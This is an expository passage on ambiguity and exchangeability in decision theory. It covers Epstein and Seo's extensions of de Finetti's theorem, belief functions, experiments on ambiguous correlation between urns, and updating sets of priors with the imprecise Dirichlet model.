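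3. A prior that minimises the mixture must therefore minimise each of its parts, including f\* and f. Since f\* and f share a minimising prior, mixing them brings no gain.

Orthogonal Independence excludes a bettor who knows that exactly one draw comes from a different urn, because she gains by mixing a bet on green on the first draw with a bet on green on the second, and the condition rules out that gain. It also excludes someone who knows the chance on each toss but not how the tosses are correlated. More surprisingly, it excludes ambiguity about a shared composition, because a maxmin bettor who is sure that all draws share one unknown p gains by mixing a bet on green on the first draw with a bet on yellow on the second.

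The other new axiom, Superconvexity, concerns how large the gains from hedging are. Let g\* and h\* be acts on the first n draws that do not hedge one another, with g\* paying at least as much as h\* on every sequence. Write θⁿf for the act f moved n draws later. The axiom requires that

W(f) = U(g\*·θⁿf) − U(h\*·θⁿf)

be a concave function of f. In words, mixing later acts must bring at least as large a gain when she multiplies them by the higher payoffs g\* as when she multiplies them by h\*. With g\* = 1 and h\* = ½, for instance, the mixture of heads then tails with tails then heads brings a gain of 0.12 in one case and 0.06 in the other. With g\* = 1 and h\* = 0, the axiom reduces to the uncertainty aversion of Gilboa and Schmeidler. Epstein and Seo once thought that Superconvexity followed from the other axioms, and they leave open whether it does.

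### Independent and indistinguishable draws

In de Finetti's theorem the building blocks are i.i.d. measures. Their counterparts here are utilities that Epstein and Seo call IID, in capitals, for independently and indistinguishably distributed. A maxmin utility V is IID if it satisfies Symmetry and

V(f·g) = V(f)V(g)

whenever f and g depend on different draws. If f is as good to her as a 0.3 chance of the prize, and g is as good as a 0.4 chance, then winning both should be as good as a 0.12 chance, provided that she sees no connection between the draws.

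The simplest example comes from work that Walley published with Terrence Fine in 1982. Take a set L of probability laws for one draw, and form every product measure

ℓ₁ ⊗ ℓ₂ ⊗ ℓ₃ ⊗ …, with each ℓᵢ in L.

Under each of these measures the draws are independent, but each draw may have a different law from L. If there are two colours and L is closed and convex, L is an interval of chances for green. The values 0.09 and 0.21 above came from this product set with the interval [0.3, 0.7]. The product rule holds because the worst law for one draw doesn't restrict the worst law for another. Other sets besides Walley and Fine's also satisfy this rule. Other IID utilities give the same values as Walley and Fine's set to every act on a single draw but different values to some acts on several draws, so an interval for each draw doesn't determine the value of every act.

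A bettor usually has something to learn about the common part of the draws, such as the coin's physical bias. Epstein and Seo prove that a maxmin bettor satisfies Symmetry, Orthogonal Independence and Superconvexity exactly when

U(f) = ∫ V(f) dμ(V)

for some probability measure μ over IID utilities, and that μ is unique. If every V uses a Walley–Fine set, μ is a single prior over intervals. De Finetti's bettor is uncertain which number p describes every draw. This bettor is uncertain which interval does, and within the interval she assigns no probabilities at all. If every interval has length zero, the formula reduces to de Finetti's.

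Suppose she thinks that two intervals for the chance of heads, [0.2, 0.4] and [0.6, 0.8], are equally likely. The coin is biased one way or the other, and technique can shift the chance of heads by up to 0.1 in either direction. She values a bet on heads at ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.4, and a bet on tails at 0.4 as well.

She values two heads in a row at ½ × 0.04 + ½ × 0.36 = 0.20. A lottery with a known 0.4 chance of winning, which she considers as good as one bet on heads, would win twice in a row with a chance of only 0.16. Epstein and Seo show that repeating the bet is never worse than repeating the lottery. If f depends on the first n draws and is as good as a sure p, then f·θⁿf is at least as good as a sure p². This holds because each IID utility values the repetition at V(f)², and the average of a square is at least the square of the average. The same inequality explains why exchangeable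 draws cannot be negatively correlated in de Finetti's model, but here it holds even though she has no single probability for either draw.

In *De Finetti meets Ellsberg*, Epstein and Seo suggest using bets on long-run frequencies to help form a prior over intervals. The bettor values a bet that the share of heads stays between a and b in the long run at the probability under μ that the interval lies within [a, b]. In the example, she assigns a value of 0.5 to a bet that the share stays at or below one half. She need not think the share will ever settle down, since people with different techniques could push it up and down indefinitely.

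### When the model reduces to de Finetti's

For a bettor who satisfies the three axioms, Epstein and Seo prove that each of the following conditions implies the other two:

- She maximizes expected utility, so de Finetti's model applies.
- She satisfies Strong Exchangeability for acts on the first two draws.
- She satisfies Independence for acts on the first draw alone.

Independence for a single draw can settle how she sees the relation between draws. Suppose she satisfies it. The gain from mixing is never negative under any IID utility, and the average gain is zero, so the gain is zero for almost all of them. Each of these utilities has a single law ℓ for one draw. By the product rule, it values a bet on green then yellow at ℓ(g)ℓ(y), and likewise for every other sequence. These values add up to 1. Every prior in the corresponding set must give each sequence at least that probability, and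 its own probabilities also add up to 1, so they must equal these values. The set therefore contains only one measure, which is i.i.d., and averaging such measures gives de Finetti's model.

So if this bettor prefers a sure ½ to an even-looking bet on either colour of a single draw, she must also doubt that the draws are alike. Epstein and Seo find this connection intuitive, but it seems too strong for an ordinary Ellsberg urn, because someone may be averse to ambiguity about the urn's contents while knowing that all the draws come from that same urn. Orthogonal Independence rules out her preferences, so the theorem describes doubts about technique but not every kind of ambiguity about repeated draws.

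### Four comparisons between urns

In *De Finetti meets Ellsberg*, Epstein and Seo bring the two motives for hedging together. They consider a series of urns, each with 100 balls of two colours, and one draw from each urn. Their combined model replaces the single prior over intervals by a set M of priors:

U(f) = min over μ in M of ∫ V_J(f) dμ(J),

where V_J is the Walley–Fine utility for the interval J. If all the intervals have length zero, this is the single-law model, in which one unknown composition governs every draw. If M has one member, it is the single-prior model.

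The table applies each model to four comparisons, with green and yellow replacing the original red and blue. The single-law bettor thinks every urn has the same p, somewhere in [0.3, 0.7]. The single-prior bettor is certain of the interval [0.3, 0.7], but each urn may have its own p within it. The combined bettor thinks the interval is either [0.3, 0.5] or [0.5, 0.7] and has no idea which. Each cell gives the value of the row's first mixture, then the value of the alternative, and whether the model allows a strict preference for the first mixture.

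| Comparison | Single law | Single prior | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half green, half yellow on one draw, against green on that draw | 0.50, 0.30: yes | 0.50, 0.30: yes | 0.50, 0.30: yes |
| Half green, half yellow on one draw, against half green on one draw and half yellow on another | 0.50, 0.50: no | 0.50, 0.30: yes | 0.50, 0.40: yes |
| Half "green then yellow", half "yellow then green", against "green then yellow" | 0.21, 0.21: no | 0.21, 0.09: yes | 0.21, 0.15: yes |
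| Half green on one draw and half yellow on another, against green on one draw | 0.50, 0.30: yes | 0.30, 0.30: no | 0.40, 0.30: yes |

Expected utility allows none of the four strict preferences, given that she is indifferent between the colours and between the urns. Ellsberg's problem involves only the comparison in the top row, and that comparison cannot distinguish the three models. The middle rows test whether she is concerned that the urns differ, and the bottom row tests for ambiguity about what the urns have in common.

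Replacing maxmin with the smooth model, or with another way of combining priors over p, would not change either "no" in the single-law column. If all draws share p, half a bet on green plus half a bet on yellow has expected utility ½ whether the two bets concern the same draw or different draws. Any bettor who judges acts by their expected utility at each p must therefore be indifferent between the two cases. A model can express doubt about whether the urns are alike only if it allows several laws for each composition or parameter.

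The combined model satisfies Symmetry and Superconvexity but not Orthogonal Independence. Epstein and Seo had no axioms for it in 2010. They later described it as a special case of a more general model that they axiomatised in 2012.

### Copying when the draws may differ

The copying rule guaranteed at least an even chance because both draws had the same p. If the observed draw has chance ½ + d₁ of green and the next draw has chance ½ + d₂, and they are independent, copying wins with chance

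½ + 2d₁d₂.

If each draw has its own chance in [0.3, 0.7], d₁ can be −0.2 while d₂ is 0.2, so the guarantee falls to 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, below the known bet's 0.49. The table shows what several rules are worth to a maxmin bettor in the two cases.

| Rule | One shared chance in [0.3, 0.7] | A separate chance in [0.3, 0.7] for each draw |
|---|---|---|
| GG, always green | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| GK, green after green, otherwise the known bet | 0.433 | 0.357 |
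| YG, the colour not observed | 0.420 | 0.420 |
| GY, copying | 0.500 | 0.420 |
| KK, always the known bet | 0.490 | 0.490 |

With separate chances, she learns nothing about the next draw from the observed one, so copying the observed colour is worth as much as betting against it. Always taking the known bet is now the best of the nine rules, and with two observed draws it is still the best of the 81. Neither Symmetry nor the axioms for the single-prior model require her to prefer copying.

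Copying can still be a good bet even if the draws may not be identical. The formula falls below one half only if the two draws favour different colours. If an interval lies entirely on one side of one half, every draw favours the same colour, so copying wins at least half the time however much the chances vary within the interval. The bettor who thinks [0.2, 0.4] and [0.6, 0.8] equally likely values copying at 0.52. She prefers copying to the known bet, and the known bet to a plain bet on either colour, which she values at only 0.4. The combined bettor in the earlier table values copying at 0.50 and also prefers it to the known bet.

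A longer sample can help even when it carries no information about the next draw, because she can use it as a coin. Let her back green if the number of greens in the sample is even and yellow if it is odd. When n independent draws have chances p₁, …, pₙ of green, the number of greens is even with chance

½ + ½(1 − 2p₁)(1 − 2p₂) … (1 − 2pₙ).

If all the chances lie in [0.3, 0.7], each factor is between −0.4 and 0.4, so the product shrinks quickly as n grows. The rule wins with chance at least ½ − 0.2 × 0.4ⁿ, which is 0.468 for two observed draws, 0.487 for three and 0.495 for four. With four observed draws, a bettor who can commit herself to this rule must again reject the policy of always taking the known bet. The rule relies on the draws being independent and on no draw being certain to give one colour. If each chance could be anywhere from 0 to 1, the rule's guaranteed chance of winning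 would be zero.

### Is the doubt reasonable for a single urn?

One of Epstein and Seo's main examples is an economist who compares growth across countries. She can adjust for the differences she knows about, but has no assurance that the remaining differences follow one law. William Brock and Steven Durlauf made this criticism of growth research in 2001. Another example is a government that must choose the size of an airport before it knows which airlines will enter each route. The airlines' entry decisions on a route may have several equilibria. If economic theory doesn't determine which equilibrium the airlines will play, the government faces a range of possible chances of entry on each route and has no reason to think that the chances are the same on every route.

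If all the draws come from one urn, and someone puts each ball back and shakes the urn well, the bettor knows that the chance of green on every draw is the urn's proportion of green balls. She therefore has evidence that the draws are alike (evidence of symmetry) as well as the same evidence about each draw (symmetric evidence), and the single-law model suits her. To apply the interval [0.3, 0.7] separately to each draw from a half-green urn, she would have to believe that the way a person reaches into the urn could raise or lower the chance of green by 20 percentage points.

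Smaller doubts are easier to justify, since the mixing may be poor or one colour of ball may feel slightly different. For an interval centred on one half, copying still beats the known bet as long as each chance lies within about 7 percentage points of one half. So copying can be the better bet even if the draws are not exactly identical, though its margin over the known bet can be as small as one percentage point.

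She might instead suspect that someone tampers with the contents. In one of Epstein and Seo's examples, an administrator puts the same group of balls into every urn, and the other balls vary from urn to urn in a way that the bettor does not understand. If a share λ of the balls is common to all urns, and a share θ of these common balls is green, the chance of green on any draw lies in

[λθ, λθ + 1 − λ].

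The worst case for copying is an interval centred on one half, where the rule guarantees ½ − (1 − λ)²/2. If 14 of the 100 balls can vary, this is 0.4902, so copying beats the known bet whatever the common balls are. If 15 can vary, it may not. A bettor in the single-prior model with a uniform prior over θ still prefers copying even when about a third of the balls can vary, because most values of θ make every urn lean towards the same colour.

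A bettor who suspects larger differences could ask for a random order. Suppose there are nine independent draws, each with its own unknown chance in [0.3, 0.7], and a lottery chooses which one she observes and which one settles the bet. In the worst case, four draws have chances at one end of the range and five at the other. Of the 36 possible pairs, 20 combine opposite ends and match with chance 0.42, while the other 16 have equal chances and match with chance 0.58. The average chance of a match is 0.491, so copying again beats the known bet if she evaluates copying before the lottery.

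The lottery makes every prior in her set exchangeable, even if the urns are very different. As the number of draws grows, the guarantee approaches one half, the same as for a shared composition. De Cooman and Miranda prove a general version of this result. If someone with weakly invariant beliefs also comes to judge the draws exchangeable, she should pay as much for an act as the most she would already have paid for any average of its reorderings.

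## Uncertainty about how the draws are related

A bettor can know the chance of green on every draw and still not know how to value a bet on two draws together. Epstein and Seo (2010) describe such a person, who is sure that every toss of a coin is fair but has no idea how the tosses depend on one another. Levy and Razin, in *Combining Forecasts in the Presence of Ambiguity over Correlation Structures*, study people in a similar position, who understand each of several information sources but are uncertain how the sources are correlated.

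Each draw from the urn is green with probability one half, and the bettor's set of priors contains every joint distribution with this property. For two draws, these distributions differ only in the probability c that the colours match, which can be anything from 0 to 1. The sequences gg and yy each have probability c/2, and gy and yg each have probability (1 − c)/2. A maxmin bettor values a bet on "same colour" at 0 because c may be 0, and a bet on "different colours" at 0 because c may be 1. She values a bet on green at 0.5, whichever of the two draws it is on.

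Her set satisfies Symmetry, since every draw is still fair after a reordering. Yet the copying rule, which is a bet on "same colour", is worthless to her. Of the nine rules with one observed draw, the best are always backing green and always backing yellow, each worth 0.5. Her doubts would not show up in Ellsberg's problem, because she is indifferent between a bet on one draw and a bet on a fair coin.

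Three bets show why Orthogonal Independence excludes her preferences: that draw 1 is green and draw 2 yellow, that draw 2 is yellow and draw 3 green, and that draws 1 and 3 are both green. She values each at 0. Multiplying out products of bets, as in the proof that bets on different draws never hedge one another, shows that the axiom requires a single prior to minimise the expected values of all three bets. Under that prior, draws 1 and 3 would always match draw 2, yet they would never both be green. This is impossible if each draw is green half the time. She values an equal mixture of the three bets at 1/6 rather than 0.

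### Probabilities over sets of outcomes

Belief functions allow for ignorance about some things and ordinary probabilities for others. Suppose an urn holds 30 green balls, 30 yellow balls and 40 grey ones. When a grey ball is drawn, someone paints it green or yellow, and the bettor knows nothing about how this person chooses. The bettor can give probabilities to the three kinds of ball but not to the colour of a painted one. As sets of outcomes, {g} has probability 0.3, {y} has 0.3 and {g, y} has 0.4.

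The belief function ν gives each event A the total probability of the sets that guarantee it:

ν(A) = Σ m(D), summed over the sets D that lie inside A,

where m(D) is the probability of the set D. Green gets 0.3, yellow gets 0.3 and "green or yellow" gets 1, so the values of the two colours add up to only 0.6. To value an act, the bettor assumes the worst within each set and averages over the sets:

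V(f) = Σ m(D) × (lowest payoff of f on D).

This is a special case of maxmin expected utility. Her priors are all the probability measures that give every event at least its value under ν, so here the chance of green ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. The idea goes back to the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer.

With two outcomes, every interval of chances corresponds to exactly one belief function, but with more outcomes, some sets of priors correspond to none. One example is the set of priors for the bettor who knows only that each of two draws is fair. Her belief function would have to give ½ to each of four events (green on draw 1, yellow on draw 1, green on draw 2, yellow on draw 2) and 0 to every single sequence. Each ½ would then belong to a different set of sequences, so the total would be 2 rather than 1.

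Suppose someone draws from the urn repeatedly, putting each ball back, and the painter may look at all the balls before painting any. The kinds of ball are independent from draw to draw, but the painted colours can depend on one another in any way. "Same colour" is certain only if both balls are green or both are yellow from the start, which has probability 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. If either ball is grey, the painter can make the colours differ. The table compares this bettor with three others.

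| Bet | One shared chance in [0.3, 0.7] | Separate chances in [0.3, 0.7], independent draws | Grey balls, painter sees every draw | Fair draws, any dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green on one draw | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Green on both draws | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Same colour (the copying rule) | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Different colours | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0 |

The first three bettors agree about single draws and about two greens in a row. They disagree about the copying rule, which loses more than half its value without independence.

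Using a long sample as a coin flip, by betting on green if the number of observed greens is even, also fails when the dependence between draws is unknown. With independent draws and four observations, this rule guaranteed a 0.495 chance of winning. With unknown dependence, its chance of winning is known only when no ball is grey, so it guarantees only ½ × 0.6⁵, or about 0.04.

A lottery over the order of the draws still helps, provided that the painter does not know its result. Suppose the lottery picks two of 51 draws, one for the bettor to observe and one to settle the bet. In any sequence of 51 greens and yellows, enough pairs match that copying the observed color wins with a chance of at least 0.4902, just above that of the known bet. Nine draws were enough when they were independent, but here the guaranteed chance with nine is only 0.444.

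### De Finetti's theorem for belief functions

Epstein and Seo (2015), in *Exchangeable capacities, parameters and incomplete theories*, show which preferences have this structure. A capacity is a measure of likelihood that need not add up, and belief functions are one kind. Their theorem has three axioms:

- The bettor's preferences come from a belief function over sequences of draws.
- She satisfies Symmetry for bets on finitely many draws.
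- She satisfies Weak Orthogonal Independence. If neither A′ nor A depends on any draw that B depends on, then A′ is at least as good as A exactly when ½A′ + ½B is at least as good as ½A + ½B. All three are bets on finitely many draws.

These axioms hold exactly when her utility is

U(f) = ∫ V_ν(f) dμ(ν)

for some probability measure μ over belief functions for a single draw, and μ is unique. V_ν is the value of f when the kinds of ball are independent, with the probabilities that ν describes, and the painter is unrestricted. With two colours, μ is a prior over intervals of chances, as it was in the single-prior model.

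The proof turns the problem back into de Finetti's:

1. A belief function over sequences amounts to an ordinary probability measure over sets of sequences.
2. Weak Orthogonal Independence implies that mixing bets on different draws brings no gain. On any set, the lowest payoff of a mixture is at least the average of the separate lowest payoffs, so the two must be equal on almost every set. Each set must then contain a sequence that is worst for both bets at once. This can hold for all such bets only if any colour possible on one draw can occur together with any colour possible on another.
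3. Each set is therefore a sequence of green, yellow and grey balls. Symmetry makes the probability measure over these sequences exchangeable, and de Finetti's theorem for three colours makes it a mixture of i.i.d. measures.

The result is much easier to interpret than the 2010 theorem, which averaged over IID utilities, a class about which little is known beyond two examples. The newer result's weak point is its first axiom, which describes a formula instead of behaviour. Epstein and Seo acknowledge this and point to other work that derives the formula from choices.

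They also give a test for doubts about dependence. Consider a bet that draws 1 and 2 match and a bet that draws 1 and 3 match. With the grey balls, each bet is worth 0.18, but an equal mixture of the two is worth 0.216. The gain comes from cases, with total probability 0.072, in which the first ball is grey and the other two are one green and one yellow. Whatever colour the painter chooses, the first ball must match one of the others, so the mixture pays ½. Neither a shared composition nor separate chances with independent draws would produce any gain, so a preference for the mixture points to doubts about dependence in particular.

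The theorem does not cover a bettor who knows that every draw is fair but doubts how the draws are related. As in the 2010 model, a bettor who sees no ambiguity in a single draw must be de Finetti's bettor, so only someone who finds each draw ambiguous can have such doubts.

Like Orthogonal Independence, the weaker axiom excludes aversion to ambiguity about a shared composition. It suits a person who has no reason to rule out any pattern.

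### A theory that leaves something open

Many economic models have a gap that resembles the unknown painter, including the model of a government that must choose the size of an airport. In Epstein and Seo's version, from *De Finetti meets Ellsberg*, each route has one large and one small airline that might enter. If the airport served only one route, building a small airport would be a bet that only the small airline enters, and building a large one would be a bet that the large airline enters, with or without its rival. The government expects a Nash equilibrium, in which neither airline could do better by changing only its own decision.

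Suppose 30 per cent of routes can support only the large airline, 30 per cent only the small one, and 40 per cent either but not both. Routes that could support either airline have two equilibria in which one airline enters for certain, and the theory does not determine which will occur. These routes correspond to the grey balls. Even if the government knows the three percentages exactly, it can say only that the large airline's chance of entering a given route is between 0.3 and 0.7. Epstein and Seo call a theory incomplete when knowing all its parameters does not determine the probabilities.

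Economic theory doesn't support assuming that each equilibrium is equally likely, independently on every route, although this assumption would give the government a probability for every event. An airport serves many routes, so it matters how their outcomes are related. A plan that succeeds only if the same airline enters both of two routes is guaranteed a 0.42 chance of success if equilibria are selected independently across routes, and a 0.18 chance if they may not be. The 2014 model assumes that the airlines' randomization is independent across routes, whereas the belief-function model allows any dependence.

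The 2015 paper analyzes a simpler game, from the economist Boyan Jovanovic, in which two firms either both enter a market or both stay out. Each firm's cost of entry is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A firm that enters earns √η if the other firm also enters and nothing otherwise. With probability η, both costs are below √η, and there are two equilibria, one where both firms enter and one where both stay out. Otherwise, the only equilibrium is for both to stay out. The chance of entry therefore lies between 0 and η.

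Suppose η is known to be 0.36, and a policy maker must predict the share of markets that firms will enter, with a penalty equal to the squared error. Epstein and Seo's formulas give a best prediction of 0.36 for one market, 0.25 for two, and close to 0.18 for a very large number. In one market the share can only be 0 or 1, and the worst case for a prediction below one half is that the firms enter whenever they can. Over many markets the share could be anything from 0 to 0.36, and predicting the midpoint minimizes the largest possible error. An expected utility maximizer with exchangeable beliefs would make the same prediction for any number of markets.

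The model also implies that if ambiguity keeps an investor from buying or short-selling a stock when it is the only one available, adding more stocks will not change her mind, because the unexplained parts of their returns do not hedge one another.

### Bets on one urn or on two

In *Ambiguous Correlation* (2019), Epstein and Halevy tested whether people care about not knowing how urns are related. Subjects at the University of British Columbia faced two urns, each holding two balls that could be red or black. They knew nothing else about the urns or how they were related. One ball would be drawn from each urn. Subjects chose between bets on the colour of the ball from a single urn and bets on whether the two balls would have the same colour or different colours.

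Someone who prefers a bet on red to one on "same", and a bet on black to one on "different", cannot be using a single probability measure. The probabilities of red and black add up to 1, and so do those of "same" and "different", so red and black cannot both be more likely than the alternatives they are preferred to. Aversion to ambiguity about the relation between the urns would explain these preferences, because that relation affects only the bets on "same" and "different". The opposite preferences also contradict a single measure, and suggest that the person is more averse to ambiguity about the contents of one urn than about the relation between the two.

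An indifferent subject still has to choose, so an ordinary choice shows only that one bet is at least as good as the other. To identify strict preferences, Epstein and Halevy asked each question in three versions. Both bets paid $25 in the first version, and a different one of the two paid $26 in each of the others. A subject who takes red for $25 over "same" for $26 strictly prefers red. One who always takes the $26 bet may be indifferent, or may have a preference worth less than a dollar. Taking the $25 bet both times is inconsistent for anyone who prefers more money to less.

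A separate group filled in price lists, making 20 choices for each bet between the bet and sure amounts from $0 to $25. A preference between two bets counted as strict if the subject switched to the sure amount at points at least two lines apart.

In 2015, 153 people made pairwise choices and 77 filled in price lists. Of these, 129 and 74 respectively gave usable, consistent answers and were kept. Earlier versions with higher prizes, run in 2013 and 2014, left 111 subjects. *No Two Experiments Are Identical* (Epstein and Halevy, 2014) describes the first, in which the prizes were $100 and $101.

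| Pattern of choices | 2013–14, pairwise (111) | 2015, pairwise (129) | 2015, price lists (74) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bets on one urn preferred | 37% | 19% | 34% |
| Bets on both urns preferred | 9% | 8% | 24% |
| No clear preference | 41% | 47% | 31% |
| Clear preferences that fit a single probability measure | 13% | 26% | 11% |

Subjects also faced Ellsberg's choice between one of these urns and an urn known to be half red. In the order of the table's columns, 59, 47 and 41 per cent were strictly averse to ambiguity in this choice. Behaviour in the two problems is only loosely related. In the price lists, 70 per cent of those whose Ellsberg choices contradicted a single measure also made choices that did so in the new problem, compared with 44 per cent of the rest. In the 2015 pairwise choices, the shares were 32 and 23 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

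#### Which models can explain the choices

The most informative subjects prefer a known urn in Ellsberg's problem and also prefer one urn to two. They were 28 of the 111 earlier subjects, 12 of the 129 and 9 of the 74. No model in which every prior is a mixture of i.i.d. draws can describe them. Under each such prior, the two balls match with probability at least one half, so "same" is at least as good as a bet on a fair coin. An ambiguity-averse subject prefers the coin to red, so she should also prefer "same" to red. This argument applies to maxmin, the smooth model and every other criterion that follows any ranking on which all the priors agree.

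Allowing each urn its own chance of red does not produce the preference for betting on one urn if the draws are independent and the interval is centred on one half. If the interval's lower end is a, a bet on red is worth a, while bets on "same" and "different" are worth 2a(1 − a) each, which is more than a for any a between 0 and ½. With the belief function for the same interval, "same" and "different" are worth 2a² each, which is less than a. The preference for one urn therefore comes from doubts about dependence between the draws, since doubts only about differences between the urns produce the opposite preference.

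Subjects in the earlier experiments also chose directly between "same" and "different". Of the 111 subjects, 33 strictly preferred "different" and 7 strictly preferred "same". Mixtures of i.i.d. draws cannot explain a strict preference for "different" either, since they make "same" at least as likely. But this preference need not involve ambiguity, because a subject may think that the experimenter filled both urns from one limited stock of balls, so that more red balls in one urn leave fewer for the other.

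Epstein and Halevy propose a model that separates three sources of uncertainty. The bettor first considers whether the urns are identical or have opposite compositions, then how many red balls there are, and finally which balls come up. She uses a separate utility function for each stage. If she gives equal probability to identical and opposite urns, she prefers a bet on one urn when she is more averse to uncertainty about the relation than about the composition. If people vary enough, the model can produce every pattern in the data, so its fit is only weak evidence for it.

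#### Objections to the design

Some subjects may prefer a bet on one ball simply because it is easier to understand. In a 2014 experiment, one group bet on two urns that were each known to hold one red and one black ball, so every bet had an even chance. When choosing between bets on one urn and bets on two, 20 of the 43 subjects still showed a strict preference, compared with 50 of 78 in the main treatment.

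Another group bet on two draws, with replacement, from a single urn of unknown composition, so they could not be uncertain about how two urns were related. Eight of 37 strictly preferred the bet on one draw to the bet on "same", compared with 34 of 75 in the main treatment. Both differences are statistically significant, so complexity does not explain the whole effect, though it may well explain a large part.

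Subjects might also have hedged between questions, because only one randomly chosen question counted for payment. By choosing red in one question and black in another, a subject could get an even chance of winning overall, and her choices would look like a preference for one urn. The experimenters selected the question before anyone chose and sealed its number in an envelope, so that subjects would be less inclined to treat their answers as a mixture. In 2013 and 2014 subjects also had to settle on one colour in advance, which ruled out this hedge. Preferences for one urn were more common in those years than in the 2015 pairwise choices, so hedging is unlikely to be their main cause.

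It is harder to say how common these preferences are. In 2015, 27 per cent of subjects made pairwise choices between one urn and two that were inconsistent with any single probability measure, compared with 58 per cent in the price lists. Subjects with a mild preference may not have been willing to give up a dollar for it, which would make the pairwise figure too low. Epstein and Halevy also suggest that the pairwise questions may be harder and so produce noisier answers.

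## Updating a set of priors after the draws

A bettor who sees the sample before choosing a bet must first update her set of priors, and there is more than one way to do this. The most common is prior-by-prior updating, which applies Bayes' rule to each prior separately. Under this rule, her choices after a draw can depart from the plan she preferred before it, even if all her priors are mixtures of i.i.d. distributions.

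Pires (2002), in *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, derives this way of updating from axioms about maxmin preferences before and after the sample. One axiom, consequentialism, requires that preferences after a sample not depend on what acts would have paid after other samples. Another requires that if a bettor who has seen green considers some act as good as a sure payoff c, then before the draw she is indifferent between a sure c and a plan that gives her the act after green and c after yellow. If every prior gives the sample a positive chance, a bettor who satisfies the axioms must update every prior. Pires concedes that the rule retains priors under which the sample was very unlikely, but thinks this suits a cautious person, who wouldn't reject a prior unless she was sure it was wrong.

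### The imprecise beta model

Under a beta prior with parameters a and b, the chance of green after k greens in n draws is (k + a)/(n + a + b). Let s = a + b be the prior's strength and t = a/s the chance of green before any draw. Peter Walley's imprecise beta model fixes s and includes every t between 0 and 1. With s = 2 the chance of green after the sample is (k + 2t)/(n + 2), so over the whole set it ranges from

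k/(n + 2) to (k + 2)/(n + 2).

Before any draw, the probability that the next ball is green ranges from 0 to 1 across the set of priors. After 7 greens in 10 draws the range is 0.58 to 0.75, and after 70 in 100 it is 0.686 to 0.706. Some priors come arbitrarily close to each end of the range, and a maxmin bettor uses the lower end to value a bet on green and the upper end to value a bet against it. With more than two colours, Dirichlet distributions replace the beta distributions, and statisticians call the result the imprecise Dirichlet model.

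Walley wanted a model for someone who starts with no information. *Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2007) cites his proof that strict principles of ignorance leave only the vacuous model, in which every uncertain event has lower probability 0 and upper probability 1. A bettor with vacuous beliefs about sequences can't learn, because her set of priors includes some under which a green draw makes yellow nearly certain. Walley therefore proposed near-ignorance priors, which are vacuous about some events but not all. With s = 2, the bettor has no idea what colour the next ball will be, but she gives at most a 1/3 chance that the next two balls differ in colour.

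*The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (Bernard, 2006) repeats Walley's example of a closed bag of marbles from which six draws give blue, green, blue, blue, green and red. With s = 2, the chance that the next marble is red ranges from 1/8 to 3/8, whether the marbles are sorted into "red" and "other" or into red, blue, green and "other". Under a uniform prior, the chance is 1/4 with the first set of categories and 1/5 with the second.

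The model gives no such guidance about s. *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009) lists the values of s for some familiar single priors. With two colours, s is 2 for the uniform prior and 1 for the Jeffreys and Perks priors.

### Planning to copy, then taking the known bet

Suppose a maxmin bettor with s = 2 sees one green ball. The chance of green on the next draw now ranges from 1/3 to 1, so a bet on green is worth 1/3 to her and a bet on yellow is worth 0. She takes the known bet, which is worth 0.49. If the ball is yellow instead, the values of the two colour bets swap and she still takes the known bet.

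Before the draw she would have chosen differently. Under the prior that starts at t, the copying rule wins with chance

[1 + 2t² + 2(1 − t)²]/3,

which is lowest at t = ½, where it equals 2/3. Copying therefore guarantees her 0.667, while the plan of always taking the known bet gives her 0.49. Her two later choices each follow the maxmin criterion, yet together they make up a plan that is worse than copying under every prior in her set.

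Three of her priors show how this happens.

| Starting chance of green, t | Green after green | Yellow after yellow | Copying rule, judged in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.340 | 0.993 | 0.987 |
| 0.50 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 0.99 | 0.993 | 0.340 | 0.987 |

After a green draw, she judges the bet on green by priors like the one in the top row. That prior gave green only a 1 per cent chance of being drawn, so the bet's poor prospects after green hardly count before the draw. After a yellow draw, she judges the bet on yellow by priors like the one in the bottom row, which made yellow just as unlikely. No single prior makes copying the drawn colour look bad after both green and yellow.

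Pires's axiom doesn't prevent this. After a green draw, she values the bet on green the same as a sure 1/3. Before the draw, a plan that gives her that bet after green and a sure 1/3 after yellow is also worth 1/3 to her, as the axiom requires. But if the plan gives her a bet on yellow after yellow instead, it is worth 2/3 before the draw, even though that bet is also worth only 1/3 after a yellow draw. The axiom compares plans to sure payoffs, so it doesn't cover plans in which a bet after one sample hedges a bet after the other. Her preferences violate dynamic consistency, the condition that an act preferred after every possible sample is also preferred beforehand.

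The reversal depends on the value of s, a convention on which statisticians disagree. With s = 1, the chance of green after one green draw ranges from 1/2 to 1, so the bettor bets on green and follows the copying rule. She abandons the rule after one draw only if s is above about 1.04.

With s = 2 and two observed draws, most of the loss disappears. After two greens, green is worth 0.5, so she bets on it. After a mixed sample, each colour is worth 0.25, so she takes the known bet. This rule, GKKY, is worth 0.663 in advance, compared with 0.667 for GGYY. After more than 98 draws she never takes the known bet, because each colour is worth more than 0.49 even if the sample is evenly split.

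### Sets of priors that never learn

More draws may not change the value a bettor places on a bet, a problem philosophers call belief inertia. Suppose she is sure only that p lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and her set contains every distribution on that interval. One of these priors puts all its weight on p = 0.3, and no sample changes it. After a thousand greens in a row, a bet on green is still worth 0.3 to her and she still takes the known bet. If her set contains every distribution on the range from 0 to 1, the lowest chance of green stays at zero whatever she sees. In an urn of exactly 100 balls, however, one green draw rules out the composition with no green balls, and the lowest chance rises to 0.01.

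A bettor with inertia can still plan well. Before sampling, both of these bettors prefer the copying rule to the known bet, even though no sample will change their later valuations.

Leaving out the priors that give one composition probability 1 doesn't solve the problem. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, considers the set of beta priors of every strength. Each would eventually converge on the true composition, but some are extremely slow. With t = 0.01 and s = 1,000,000, a thousand greens in a row raise the chance of green only from 0.010 to 0.011. For any sample, some priors in the set barely change, so the range over the whole set never shrinks.

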